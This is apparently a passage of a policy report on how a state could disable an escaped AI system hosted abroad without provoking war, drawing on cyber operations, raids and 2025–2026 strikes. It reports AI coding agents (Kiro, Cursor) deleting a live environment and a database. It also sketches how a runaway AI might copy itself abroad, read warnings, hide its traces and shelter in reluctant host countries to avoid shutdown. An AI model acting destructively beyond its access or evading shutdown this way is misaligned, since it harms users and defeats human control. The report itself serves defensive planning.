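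The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a linked attack. Not everyone was reassured. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin put his certainty at 98% and that some shoppers were panic-buying.

Seven outages in seven days could happen by chance, though they look like more than bad luck. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an average week has two outages this noticeable and that they occur independently. Seven or more would then occur in about one week out of 220, or two or three times a decade. Such weeks would be more common if the outages shared an innocent cause. For example, AI tools are finding security flaws much faster than before, and organizations that rush to patch the same flaw may break their systems in the same week.

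There were also real attacks. Hackers got into a system that the Agriculture Department uses to pay farmers, the FBI was investigating a breach of its criminal information database, and intruders exposed unclassified CIA material, according to Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026). Nobody has publicly connected these attacks with the outages. Investigators in state B who search hard after an accident may likewise find an intruder who had nothing to do with it.

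Iran was an obvious suspect because it had been threatening American data centers in the Gulf, but American officials did not publicly blame it. This suggests that a government can stay calm through a frightening week, at least when most victims can explain their own failures within a day or two. B's operator could not explain its outage that quickly, because someone really had broken into the cooling controls.

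### Outages that AI tools caused

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. Amazon disputes this account. It blames the engineers for misconfiguring the tool's access, and says that this could happen with any developer tool and that the incident affected only one service, a cost calculator. Both accounts could be true, since the engineers may have given Kiro too much access and Kiro may have used it badly.

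The affected customers were in parts of mainland China, according to a later *Financial Times* story, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. An American company's AI tool had accidentally disrupted a service in a rival state. The loss of a cost calculator is unlikely to lead to war, but a similar mistake could have switched off something that Chinese officials cared about.

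Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the AI coding agent Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026 and then produced an apology. The people using Cursor knew they were using it and could look up what it had done. An AI that had escaped its developer would be much harder to trace.

### Blaming a rival, or blaming the chiller

B's officials could blame a rival for damage that a fault or a runaway AI had caused. This mistake is more likely if the rival has hidden access to B's systems. Suppose A has had such access to B's cooling controls for a year, in case of an AI emergency, and the chillers break down by themselves. B's investigators find the access and conclude that A caused the failure. A could hardly prove its innocence without showing B what it had been doing there.

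An actual takedown could lead to a similar mistake. Before A acted, the escaped AI might have deleted some of the bank's files or broken into the defense ministry's payroll. B would find this damage at the same time as the overheated servers and might blame A for all of it. An operation that A considered narrow would then look like an attack on B's banks and armed forces. To prevent this, A would need a record of the damage done before it acted.

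B could also make the opposite mistake and treat a real takedown as a fault, as Iran's engineers did when Stuxnet was damaging their centrifuges. B would stay calm at first. If it learned the truth two months later, it would have less reason to fear a first strike, because no invasion had followed. But it would be more inclined to suspect sabotage, because A had gone two months without explaining itself.

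It is hard to say which mistake governments make more often, because the known cases are the ones that somebody eventually corrected. If a government has disabled a foreign computer system and the victim still thinks it was an accident, outsiders can't count that case.

### Why a runaway AI would be hard to trace

A runaway AI might rent or steal computing power in several countries and attack from all of them. Investigators would then need records from companies under different governments, some of which might be suspects. Collecting evidence was slow even in 1998, when much of it was in the United States. Harvard handed over system records on 13 February, but on 24 February the FBI was still collecting consent from Harvard's users for a full backup.

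The AI's developer might not be able to help. If the system had copied itself to other machines without leaving a trace in the company's logs, the developer could sincerely deny that it had escaped. B might then take the denial as proof that A had invented the emergency.

Some of the usual evidence about people would also be missing. The FBI solved Solar Sunrise partly by intercepting the teenagers' data, and the teenagers confessed when agents came to their homes, but an AI has no home to search. An AI might also reuse code from published malware only because the code works, and so leave traces that point to North Korean or American hackers without trying to deceive anyone.

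Finding that an AI had carried out an attack would not rule out foreign governments either. In November 2026, the FBI warned that hackers were already using autonomous AI tools against companies, according to Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026). B would have to determine whether the AI had escaped or someone was directing it, and the same network traffic could be consistent with both.

### Weeks to attribute, hours to decide

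| Event | Early suspicion | Eventual explanation | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Teenagers in California and Israel | About three and a half weeks |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea or China | Russian military intelligence | About two weeks for officials' anonymous account, 32 months for criminal charges |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | A possible cyberattack | Voltage problems and cascading disconnections | Almost 11 months |
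| NSA outage, 2026 | A possible cyberattack | Security patching | Less than a day |

Leaders often have to speak or act before a full attribution is ready. Iran blamed Israel a day after the explosion at Natanz in 2021, and B might raise its military readiness within hours, probably too soon for a full attribution to affect that decision. The Spanish case suggests first asking the narrower question of whether there was an intruder. Red Eléctrica could report within a day that it had found none, long before anyone could explain the blackout.

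B's operator could begin by checking the cooling controls. If the logs survived, engineers might see within hours whether a part had failed or someone had changed the settings. They would then know whether to look for an intruder, though an intruder might have altered the logs.

If A admitted the takedown, it could quickly provide details that only the intruder would know, such as the account it used, the commands it sent and the exact times. B's engineers could compare these with their own records in an hour or so. A match would be strong evidence that A was responsible, and B could stop suspecting other countries or a fault. The match would not show why A did it, and A might not want to reveal so much about its access.

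The developer or A could also share the addresses of machines the AI had contacted, the accounts it had taken over and a fingerprint of its model file, which is a short code calculated from the file. Operators in other countries could use the fingerprint to search for exact copies without receiving the AI itself, but they would miss any copy the AI had altered, even slightly. A copy in a neutral country would support A's account, but if operators found nothing on the first day, B would learn very little.

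## Whether to warn the host: extremist servers in 2008 and 2016 and the Abbottabad raid

If a state warns the host country's leaders before disabling a data center there, they can object, help or tip someone off. American officials have had to weigh those possibilities at least three times, twice before disabling extremist media on foreign servers and once before sending commandos into Pakistan to find Osama bin Laden.

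### The forum that the CIA helped to run, 2008

The CIA and the Saudi government once ran an online forum for extremists as a trap, and it gave both plenty of intelligence. But by early 2008 senior American officers were convinced that people planning attacks on US forces in Iraq were using it, according to a *Washington Post* story excerpted in Nextgov's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010). The *Post* did not name the forum. Jihadica's *Spy Forums* suggested it was al-Hesbah, though with some doubt, because that site did not disappear until November 2008.

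The CIA objected to closing the forum, and the State and Justice departments joined the argument, according to the Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated*. The military prevailed. The Pentagon unit that shut down the forum also accidentally disabled about 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, which displeased the Germans and the Saudis, according to Gizmodo's *The Department of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board*, a summary of the *Post*'s reporting.

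The *Post* reported that some Saudi officials had heard about the plan beforehand, but several princes were still furious at losing the forum. Joseph Wippl, a former CIA operations officer, said in Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* that informing the Saudis would have been more tactful. Both accounts could be right if the Americans told officials who had little to do with the forum. A could make the same mistake by warning B's cybersecurity agency and assuming the prime minister would hear.

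Germany had no known part in the forum, and the Americans could hardly have warned Germany about servers they did not expect to disrupt. A would have the same problem with any host whose machines it disabled by accident. Neither Germany nor Saudi Arabia is known to have retaliated, but both were close American partners, so their restraint is poor evidence of what a rival would do.

### Operation Glowing Symphony, 2016

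In November 2016, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, attacked the Islamic State's media operation. Its operators used stolen passwords to log in to administrators' accounts, deleted battlefield videos and other files, and changed the passwords to lock the owners out. Hosting services in 35 countries, many of them American allies, held the accounts, according to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*, which summarizes a *Post* report of May 2017.

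The Obama administration argued about whether to tell the host countries. CIA Director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI Director James Comey and Director of National Intelligence James Clapper thought that acting without notice could damage relations, especially with allies. Defense Secretary Ash Carter, the military's top officer and the head of Cyber Command feared that someone would leak the plan. SC Magazine's *Report Pentagon removed online ISIS propaganda in secret operation Glowing Symphony* pointed out that an offended ally might also cooperate less in later cyber investigations. That may be why Comey favored notice.

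In the end, Washington notified 15 countries and took action in about a third of them. Not notifying the other 20 would have reduced the risk of a leak considerably. If each government independently had a hypothetical 3% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 37% with 15 governments and 66% with 35.

No leak is publicly known to have spoiled the operation. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) reports that one of Cyber Command's reviews mentions an adversary that "exploited" some opportunity connected with the operation, but that the details were redacted. The unredacted text does not link this to the notices.

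The government's papers show more about the timing than about the notices. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) lists an "Agreed" notification plan dated 4 November, four days before the order that authorized the operation. The plan is almost entirely blacked out, but it lists contacts in Israel and the Netherlands. Those countries may have been helping with the attack and not just hosting servers.

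U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* describes how other agencies formally refused to agree to the operation. Cyber Command took the dispute to the defense secretary, and a series of meetings up to cabinet level changed the plan. The command complained that the delay had prevented it from carrying out part of its original plan. The notices were probably not the only cause of the delay, since former officials told Volz that agencies also disagreed about whether to destroy Islamic State accounts or keep reading them. A's ministers would have only hours for such an argument, so they would need to settle most of it before any AI escaped.

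Despite its complaints, U.S. Cyber Command called closely coordinated notification, where required, "paramount to operational success". Its *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* found that communication was adequate during planning but "waned" after the attack began. That criticism seems to concern American agencies, but a foreign host could easily be left uninformed too. After A's first call, B would want frequent updates just when A's operators were busiest.

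American officials argued about Germany more than any other ally. According to *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* (Smeets, 2019), the United States notified the German government in some way before or after wiping propaganda from a server there, but did not ask for its consent in advance, which caused "much frustration". A host that is told of a decision already made may resent it almost as much as not being told. Still, Germany is not known to have retaliated.

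In *The American way of cyber warfare and the case of ISIS*, Work (2019) takes a more favorable view. He sees restraint in the declassified papers, which describe legal reviews, rehearsals and procedures for notifying partners, and he thinks they contradict the stereotype of "cowboy" operations. The papers support his view that the Americans were careful, but they are the attacker's own records, and a host would judge the operation by what it was told and when.

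Frustration over Glowing Symphony contributed to new rules in 2018 that require less consultation between agencies before a cyberattack, according to Volz. The State Department might therefore have less chance to argue for warning the host. Some European governments may soon also have to decide whether to warn a host before they attack. CEPA, a think tank, reported that Germany was moving to let its agencies "hack back" after attacks on its infrastructure, and that the Netherlands planned to act against hacker groups before they struck.

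### Abbottabad, 2011

Until 2008, the United States generally sought Pakistan's consent for drone strikes and gave advance notice, but intelligence suggested that Pakistani officials sometimes delayed a strike while they warned the targets. A former official said that a request for permission got one of three answers: no, "We're thinking about it", or "Oops, where did the target go?" (Chesney 2012, *Military Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*). In the summer of 2008, President George W. Bush ordered that Pakistan receive only "concurrent notification", during a strike or a few minutes after it. The CIA carried out dozens of strikes in the rest of that year, far more than in the previous four years combined, although Bush had also ordered more strikes.

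When American intelligence traced bin Laden to a compound in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad, President Barack Obama decided not to tell Pakistan. CIA Director Leon Panetta later told *TIME* that working with the Pakistanis could have jeopardized the mission because they "might alert the targets". Obama told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he had not told most of his White House staff, so he was not going to tell people he didn't know.

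Not warning Pakistan also carried a risk, because it might mistake the helicopters for an attack, so Obama insisted on a force large enough to fight its way out. Early on 2 May 2011, American commandos killed bin Laden less than a mile from Pakistan's military academy. According to Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, Pakistan scrambled aircraft while the commandos were still in the country, and Washington did not contact the Pakistanis until everyone was out of their airspace. For a short time, the two air forces could therefore have fought over an operation that was not directed at Pakistan's forces.

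Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American officer, then telephoned Pakistan's army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, and Obama called President Asif Ali Zardari. By American accounts, Kayani congratulated Mullen and wanted Obama to announce the raid quickly, so that Pakistanis would know the target had been bin Laden. Although the raid had humiliated Kayani, he preferred a public explanation to secrecy because people in Abbottabad had heard the helicopters and seen the wreck of one that crashed.

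Pakistan's first official statement was mild and called bin Laden's death a major setback for terrorist organizations. A day later, the government objected to an "unauthorized unilateral action" and said it must not become a precedent. On 5 May, Kayani warned that another such raid would lead Pakistan to review its military and intelligence cooperation with the United States, and the army announced that it would cut the number of American military personnel in the country. Parliament condemned the raid later that month. Pakistan did not use force, but it sent home many American trainers, and in July the United States withheld about $800 million in military aid.

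The raid's lasting damage to relations between the United States and Pakistan is hard to separate from the effects of other disputes. Relations were already bad because a CIA contractor had shot two men dead in Lahore in January. In November, American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the Afghan border, and Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes for seven months. The raid probably made that reaction harsher, but Pakistan might well have closed the routes without it.

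Warning Pakistan about the raid would not have prevented some of the damage. While searching for bin Laden, the CIA had used a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a vaccination campaign as cover for collecting information about the compound. Pakistan jailed him, and militants used the story to justify opposing polio vaccinators. In 2014, the White House promised that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programs this way. Similarly, B might forgive A for not warning it, but not for posing as a maintenance company to get into the cooling controls.

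Nobody can know whether Pakistan would have tipped off bin Laden. After the raid, its leaders had to explain how he had lived beside a military academy for years, and complaining about sovereignty was easier. B's government could be in a similar position if its regulators had missed the signs of an escape.

### A rule for deciding

Warning the host should make retaliation less likely, but it may also make the takedown more likely to fail. On these two considerations alone, A should warn B if:

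fall in the chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation > rise in the chance of failure × cost of failure

Suppose a warning cuts the chance of retaliation from 20% to 5% and raises the chance of failure from 10% to 25%. These figures, like all others in this part, are invented. Both chances change by 15 percentage points, so warning the host is better for A only if retaliation would harm A more than failure would.

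The rule doesn't show how to measure the harm from retaliation or from a failed operation. Retaliation by an ally might mean a few years of poor intelligence sharing, while retaliation by a nuclear-armed rival could start a war. Failure in 2016 would have left some propaganda online, but a failed emergency takedown might leave a dangerous AI at large. A's officials would probably consider that much worse than a diplomatic quarrel, so they would lean toward not warning B even if B could be trusted.

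The table compares silence, a full warning and four options in between. It sets the smaller loss at 100 and, when one loss is ten times the other, the larger at 1,000. The last three columns show A's expected loss, so lower numbers are better.

| What A does | Chance of retaliation | Chance of failure | Equal costs | Retaliation ten times worse | Failure ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
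| Says nothing | 20% | 10% | 30 | 210 | 120 |
| Gives a full warning a day ahead | 5% | 25% | 30 | 75 | 255 |
| Tells one trusted office hours ahead | 9% | 16% | 25 | 106 | 169 |
| Warns without naming the target | 15% | 12% | 27 | 162 | 135 |
| Gives a few minutes' notice | 13% | 11% | 24 | 141 | 123 |
| Calls at the moment of action | 15% | 10% | 25 | 160 | 115 |

With these figures, a full warning is clearly best if A mainly fears retaliation, and a call at the moment of action is best if A mainly fears failure. If A considers retaliation and failure equally bad, the choices in between all do a little better than either extreme, but the inputs are guesses, so such small differences don't mean much.

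A few minutes' notice would let B's leaders hear the explanation before the alarms, and perhaps keep them from raising military readiness. They could not do much for the hospital in that time. Whether the warning reached anyone at three on a Sunday morning would depend on the channels between the two governments.

If A warned a single trusted official, such as B's national security adviser, that official could prepare the cabinet and quietly alert the hospital. But officials who keep a foreign power's secret from their colleagues take a serious personal risk. If the secret came out, B's parliament might accuse the adviser of collaborating with A, and the next adviser would refuse such warnings.

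A could warn B that it was about to act against a dangerous AI system somewhere in B, without naming the target. Nobody could then move that system, though B might search all its large clusters and alert the developer by accident. The warning might also frighten B more than silence, because B's officials would not know whether A meant one server hall or the whole country's AI industry. Iran's advance notice of its 2025 strike on the American air base at Al Udeid is a more encouraging example of a warning.

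Calling B at the moment of action, much as Bush ordered for drone strikes, adds almost nothing to the chance of failure, but it tells B who is responsible. If B would otherwise have blamed a broken chiller and never found the intruder, calling could raise the chance of retaliation. A would have to weigh that risk against the danger that, without a call, B's engineers would unknowingly restart the AI.

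The rule also counts only A's losses. A warning that let the hospital switch to a backup might save lives in B, and A ought to value those lives for their own sake. The warning would also remove one of B's strongest reasons to retaliate.

### When the target is an AI

Bin Laden could have learned of the raid only if someone told him, but an escaped AI might read A's warning to B directly. If the AI could copy itself to other machines, it might also have gained access to officials' email. A would do better to have an ambassador warn a minister in person and ask the minister not to discuss it by phone or computer. That would be slow, and B's crisis staff would struggle to work without phones or computers.

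Even a warning that came too late for B's cabinet to meet could give the AI time to copy itself abroad. If its files take up one terabyte, it could send a complete copy in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or in less than a minute and a half over one ten times faster. If the AI had already copied itself widely, A would lose less by warning B, but switching off the cluster would also achieve less.

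B might want to keep the AI running. The cluster could be the center of a national program that had cost billions, and the AI's developer would probably assure ministers that the problem was under control. Officials might save a copy of the AI before agreeing to anything, or delay while engineers moved it elsewhere. They could do this without sympathizing with the AI if they doubted A's motives or feared falling behind. The Pakistani officials who allegedly warned militants are a discouraging precedent, although B would have a reason to cooperate that they may have lacked, since the AI could harm B next.

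A's choice of whom to warn could also affect where its targets operate. Smeets warned that Russia and other adversaries could deliberately route their operations through American allies that do not want US forces disrupting their networks. An AI that had read about these disputes could similarly try to avoid shutdown by moving to countries whose governments A would be reluctant to offend.

In some cases, though, a warning would make success more likely. B's engineers know the building and can enter it. They could cut power to the AI cluster while leaving the hospital's servers on, and disconnect network cables that A cannot reach. They might also discover that A was wrong and the AI had never escaped. In 2008 the Saudi government was helping to run the forum, so it could presumably have had the forum closed without disrupting servers in Germany. Cyber Command proposed something similar in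 2016, passing some targets to allied partners, according to C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020). Officials have said that partners sometimes have better access or fewer legal restrictions.

If B could switch the AI off more reliably than A, both sides of the rule would favor a warning. B would also have no foreign attack to respond to, because its own people would have switched the AI off. A would still need a way to check that they had switched it off completely and had not kept a copy running.

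Asking carries a risk that the rule leaves out. If B refused and A went ahead, A could no longer say it had no time to ask, and B's leaders would have to explain why a foreign state had ignored their answer. A should decide before it calls whether it would accept a refusal. If it would not, it should tell B what it is about to do instead of pretending to ask.

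## Two strikes of 2025 that were declared limited: Al Udeid and Operation Sindoor

If state A tells state B about a takedown, it will almost certainly add that it wants no wider conflict. India and Iran both gave assurances of that kind about attacks in 2025. India attacked sites in Pakistan in May, and the two countries fought for four days. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in June, and the United States did not retaliate.

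### Al Udeid, 23 June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on the night of 21 to 22 June by bombing three Iranian nuclear sites. President Trump threatened to answer any retaliation with far greater force, but he also had his envoy, Steve Witkoff, tell the Iranians that he wanted to negotiate. Iran replied that it would talk only after taking revenge on American targets, according to Axios' *Trump declares victory as Iran, Israel acknowledge shaky ceasefire* (2025).

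A White House official told Axios that before firing on 23 June, Iran told Washington through Qatar what it would hit and when. Immediately after the attack, the official said, Iran sent word that it would not strike American targets again, and the White House replied, also through Qatar, that it would not retaliate and was still ready to negotiate. That evening Trump got Israel's agreement to a ceasefire, and Qatar settled the terms with Iran.

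Iran's public statements were less consistent. The Supreme National Security Council said Iran had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs, and that the base it targeted was far from Qatari homes. The Revolutionary Guard called the same attack "devastating and powerful", according to Axios' *No casualties reported after Iran missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar* (2025). Trump called it "very weak" and thanked Iran for "early notice", which he said prevented any deaths or injuries (Axios' *Trump calls for ending war after Iran's retaliatory missile attack* (2025)).

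Other accounts of the notice differ. The Jerusalem Post cited a regional source who told Reuters that Iran had given notice through two diplomatic channels hours ahead, and had also told Qatar. In July, Trump told a rally that the Iranians had called to say they had to "take a shot at us", and that he answered, "Go ahead," according to TRT World (2025). Trump's version sounds more like an agreement than the White House official's does, but he was entertaining a crowd and may have embellished it.

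The number of missiles is uncertain. Trump said there were 14, the same as the number of large bombs, while Qatar's military counted 19, according to Janes. If Qatar was right, Iran did not match the number of bombs exactly, and nobody in Washington objected to the difference.

### Qatar, hit in someone else's quarrel

Qatar had taken no part in bombing Iran and had condemned Israel for doing so. Iran insisted that its missiles posed no threat to its "friendly and brotherly" neighbor. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still condemned the attack as a "flagrant violation" of Qatar's sovereignty and reserved the right to respond in kind (*Qatar Strongly Condemns Attack That Targeted Al-Udeid Air Base*, 2025). Qatar summoned Iran's ambassador the next day. In a letter to the UN, Qatar (2025) also rejected Iran's claim of self-defense.

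Majed al-Ansari, the spokesman for Qatar's foreign ministry, told CNN that officials were discussing how to retaliate when Trump called about a possible ceasefire. "All options were on the table," he said, according to Salem's *How Qatar defused Iran’s attack on the largest US-run base*. As a small state that had just been bombed, Qatar had reason to exaggerate how close it came to retaliating. But Trump's call gave it a more attractive option in mediation, which is central to its foreign policy.

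Accounts conflict on whether Iran warned Qatar. TRT World's *Iran gave prior warning to Qatar before attacking US base* summarizes a *New York Times* story in which anonymous Iranians said they had coordinated the attack with Qatari officials. Al-Ansari denied any direct warning and called the attack "a complete surprise". But a Qatari general said the country had known in advance, and Nicholas Hopton, a former British ambassador, saw an element of "choreography" in Qatar's quick turn to mediation, according to Deccan Herald's *How Qatar helped broker Israel-Iran ceasefire*.

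American intelligence and Qatar's radar could explain how Qatar knew, and a Qatari official told CNN that the target was clear an hour before the attack. That explanation is harder to reconcile with the White House official's claim that Iran sent its notice through Qatar. If Qatar did pass the notice on, it would not want to say so, because people might conclude that it had consented to an attack on its soil. For the same reason, B's leaders might deny that they were warned, and A would then get no public credit for the warning.

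Iran's president telephoned the emir on 24 June to express regret. Qatar's foreign ministry published two English versions of what the prime minister said about the call. *Attack on Al-Udeid Base Unacceptable* (2025) reports that the president regretted that the target was in Qatar. *HE the Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs* reports that he acknowledged that Qatar was the target. The difference is probably one of translation, but a host will care whether an attacker apologizes for hitting it or only for the target's location.

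Dawn's *Ceasefire brokered with Iran after Washington request for liaison, Qatar's PM says* (2025) reported that the prime minister said the attack had scarred relations and hoped they would recover. In February 2026, Iran attacked Qatar again. The prime minister said this "did not reflect good faith", according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs Receives Phone Call* (2026). JNS's *Qatar shot down Iranian bombers minutes from striking US base* reported that Qatar shot down two Iranian bombers in March, and that he told Iran's foreign minister that Tehran had "no genuine desire" to reduce tensions. Qatar would probably have shot at approaching bombers whatever Iran had said in 2025. Still, Iran's regret in June 2025 counted for little once it had attacked again, and A should expect a second takedown in the same country to be received much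 worse than the first.

### Operation Sindoor, 7 May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 25 Indians and a Nepali tourist near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting the attackers, which Pakistan denied. Between 1:05 and 1:30 a.m. on 7 May, India's air force hit nine places in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. India had not struck across the two countries' settled border since 1971, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

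In a release, the Indian government called its actions "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had spared Pakistan's military facilities (reproduced in Embassy of India in Hanoi's *OPERATION SINDOOR*). Later that morning, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri used almost the same words, adding "proportionate" and "responsible" (Embassy of India in Hanoi's *Press briefing by India's Foreign Secretary* (2025)).

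Pakistan called the strikes an act of war, said they killed 31 people, and claimed to have shot down several Indian aircraft. India had warned that it would respond to any attack on its military. On 8 May it accused Pakistan of sending drones and missiles against military targets in at least 15 places overnight, according to the Press Information Bureau's *PAKISTAN’S BID TO ESCALATE NEGATED* (2025). India called its reply "proportionate" too. The attacks grew until a ceasefire on 10 May.

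### When did India tell Pakistan?

After the ceasefire, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said on camera that India had sent Pakistan a message "at the start of the operation". Firstpost quotes him as saying the message was, "We are striking at terrorist infrastructure and we are not striking at the military." He said Pakistan's military could therefore stay out of it but "chose not to take that good advice". Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, said that informing Pakistan at the start was "a crime" and asked how many aircraft India had lost as a result.

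The foreign ministry replied on 17 May that Jaishankar had meant India sent the message in the early phase after the operation began, according to The Tribune's *MEA rejects claims that India alerted Pakistan before launching Operation Sindoor*. Five days later, its spokesman said India's head of military operations had delivered the message to his Pakistani counterpart after the operation had ended (The Week's *India informed Pak about Op Sindoor after attacks on terror infrastructure* (2025)). Jaishankar then told a parliamentary committee that India had informed Pakistan 30 minutes after the strikes, according to IANS's *Op Sindoor timeline clear*.

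His original wording about not interfering fits an ongoing operation slightly better, though he could have meant staying out of any further fighting. If the final version is right, India issued its press release before the military call, so Pakistani officers might have learned of India's limited aims from the news.

Gandhi's criticism also shows why governments hesitate to give notice. Trump could thank Iran for a warning that protected Americans, but Indian ministers had to insist that they had not warned anyone. If A lost an operation, or an agent, after calling B, A's own opposition would ask the same question Gandhi did.

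### What might explain the difference

| Possible explanation | Al Udeid | Operation Sindoor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before the attack | About half an hour after it |
| Casualties | None | 31 dead, by Pakistan's count |
| Territory | Qatar's, at an American base | Pakistan's own |
| Pressure at home | Many of Trump's supporters opposed a long war | An attack by Pakistan's main rival made inaction embarrassing |
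| Go-between | Qatar | None known in the first hours, but a direct military line |
| Claims of success | Everyone claimed victory within about a day | Pakistan claimed downed aircraft immediately; both sides claimed victory later |

Nearly every row favors calm in the first case and fighting in the second, so two cases cannot reveal which explanation matters most.

For anyone planning a takedown, the most attractive explanation for Trump's restraint is that Iran gave notice. An attacker who wanted to kill Americans would not have told them when to take cover, so the notice was a credible signal of limited intent. But Trump thanked Iran for the lives the notice saved, and perhaps he would have been just as calm if Iran had given no notice and missed. Washington also had a precedent. Iran gave warning before firing at an American base in Iraq in January 2020, and Trump did not retaliate then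 either.

Iran was only partly responsible for the lack of casualties. The base was largely empty, and Qatar reported intercepting 18 of the 19 missiles. Satellite images later showed damage to a dome that housed secure communications equipment. If the missile that got through had landed among soldiers, Trump would have found it very hard to call the attack weak, whatever Iran had promised.

Being struck on its own territory cannot fully explain why Pakistan retaliated, because Qatar was also struck on its own soil and did not. The strikes on Pakistan killed people and humiliated a military power facing its main rival. The strike on Qatar killed no one, and Qatar had to go on living beside Iran, a far larger neighbor.

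The effect of pressure at home is harder to test because leaders seldom admit to it. Trump had publicly threatened Iran, which should have made restraint politically difficult, yet he ignored his own threat within hours, partly because he could mock Iran's attack. Pakistan's leaders did not have that option after India's attack killed 31 people, though outsiders cannot tell whether the public, the army or their own anger pushed them hardest.

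A trusted go-between clearly helped in June, when Qatar carried messages both ways within hours. India and Pakistan could already talk directly, but India's message gave Pakistan nothing to gain. In June, Iran promised to stop and the White House offered talks, while India, by Jaishankar's account, advised Pakistan's military not to interfere.

The evidence for the face-saving explanation is mixed. Iran, Israel and the United States all declared victory after the June war, as Semafor noted, and Pakistan now celebrates 10 May every year. But Pakistan did not stop after announcing that it had shot down Indian aircraft on the first night, which suggests that a claimed success was not enough.

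The table omits what may be the biggest difference between the two cases, which is whether the side that was struck saw the strike as retaliation. The United States had bombed Iran the day before, so American officials expected a response and could treat the exchange as finished when it came. India also saw its strikes as retaliation, for the killings at Pahalgam. But Pakistan denied any part in those killings, so it saw the strikes as an unprovoked attack that it had to answer.

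India and Pakistan fought even though both have nuclear weapons, while the United States held back despite having much less to fear from Iran. This is the opposite of what we would expect if nuclear weapons made states more cautious. A therefore cannot count on the caution that players in the CSIS war games showed toward nuclear powers.

Pakistan may have fully believed India's statement that it wanted no escalation, and still hit back to make the next attack less likely. Trump already wanted to end the war, and might have let Iran's strike pass even if he had doubted Iran's promise. Neither reaction directly shows whether the other side's assurances were credible.

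### Declared limits in the 2026 war

The war of 2026 provides a few more tests, and in the first, advance notice did not prevent an attack. On 3 May, an American official privately told Iran about an operation to guide ships through the Strait of Hormuz and warned it not to interfere. Iran attacked American warships, commercial vessels and the UAE the next day, according to Axios' *White House gave Iran private message before new Hormuz operation* (2026). Iran could have understood that the operation was limited and still objected, because control of the strait was one of its main sources of leverage. The Americans chose to treat Iran's attacks as too small to end the ceasefire.

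In June, the US military called its strikes on Iranian air defenses and radars a "proportional response" to the loss of a helicopter whose crew had survived. Missiles were soon flying toward the Gulf states and Jordan. Trump wrote that Iran would "have to pay the price!!!", according to Gulf Today's *Trump says Iran will have to pay the price after tit-for-tat strikes* (2026). Iranian officials had to decide which statement to believe, and a careful planner would have prepared for what the president threatened.

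Actually stopping seems to have worked better. The Pentagon suspended its bombing in late July after 13 nights of strikes, and neither side reported an attack over the next two days. An Iranian source told Hafezi and Satter of Reuters that Iran's position was "attack for attack" and that Iran had told Washington this. Two quiet days are weak evidence, but each side could see for itself whether the other was still firing.

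### From a punitive strike to a takedown

Calling its action "limited" would do almost nothing for A by itself. A saboteur could say the same, and Pakistan fought even though India had used similar language. What A visibly leaves alone may matter more. But India held back from striking Pakistani military sites, which presumably made its own aircraft easier to shoot down, and Pakistan still retaliated.

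Notice would be more persuasive if A gave it early enough to put its operation at risk. Iran gave the Americans time to prepare. A last-minute call would do much less to prove A's sincerity, because a saboteur could safely make the same call once B could no longer protect the cluster. However, an earlier call might leak to the AI.

A could also promise that it had finished, as Iran did in its second message. Each hour without further action would make the promise a little more believable to B. But if A later found a copy of the AI in another building and disabled that too, B would remember the promise, much as Qatar remembered Iran's regret.

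Both strikes of 2025 were meant as punishment, which limits the comparison. Iran wanted Americans to see that it had hit back, and India wanted to deter future attacks. A would have no reason to punish B, so unlike Iran or India, it could apologize and help restore the hospital's records without defeating its own purpose.

B, however, would not think it had provoked A. Like Pakistan, it would see A's action as the first attack in a new conflict. The Americans could move soldiers and aircraft out of Al Udeid, but a hospital cannot move its patients' records out of a data center in an hour. Even if A gave notice and stopped when it said it would, it could still cause the deaths that Iran avoided.

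## The Norwegian rocket of 1995 and the crisis channels that exist now

Iran's notice in June 2025 reached Americans who could act on it. In January 1995, by contrast, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a nuclear missile, even though Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier.

### The missing notice

On 21 December 1994, scientists at the Andøya rocket range in northern Norway had their foreign ministry notify neighboring countries of an upcoming launch, as they always did. They planned to launch a rocket between 15 January and 10 February to study the northern lights, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). The range had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger. It was about the size of a Trident II, a nuclear missile carried by American submarines.

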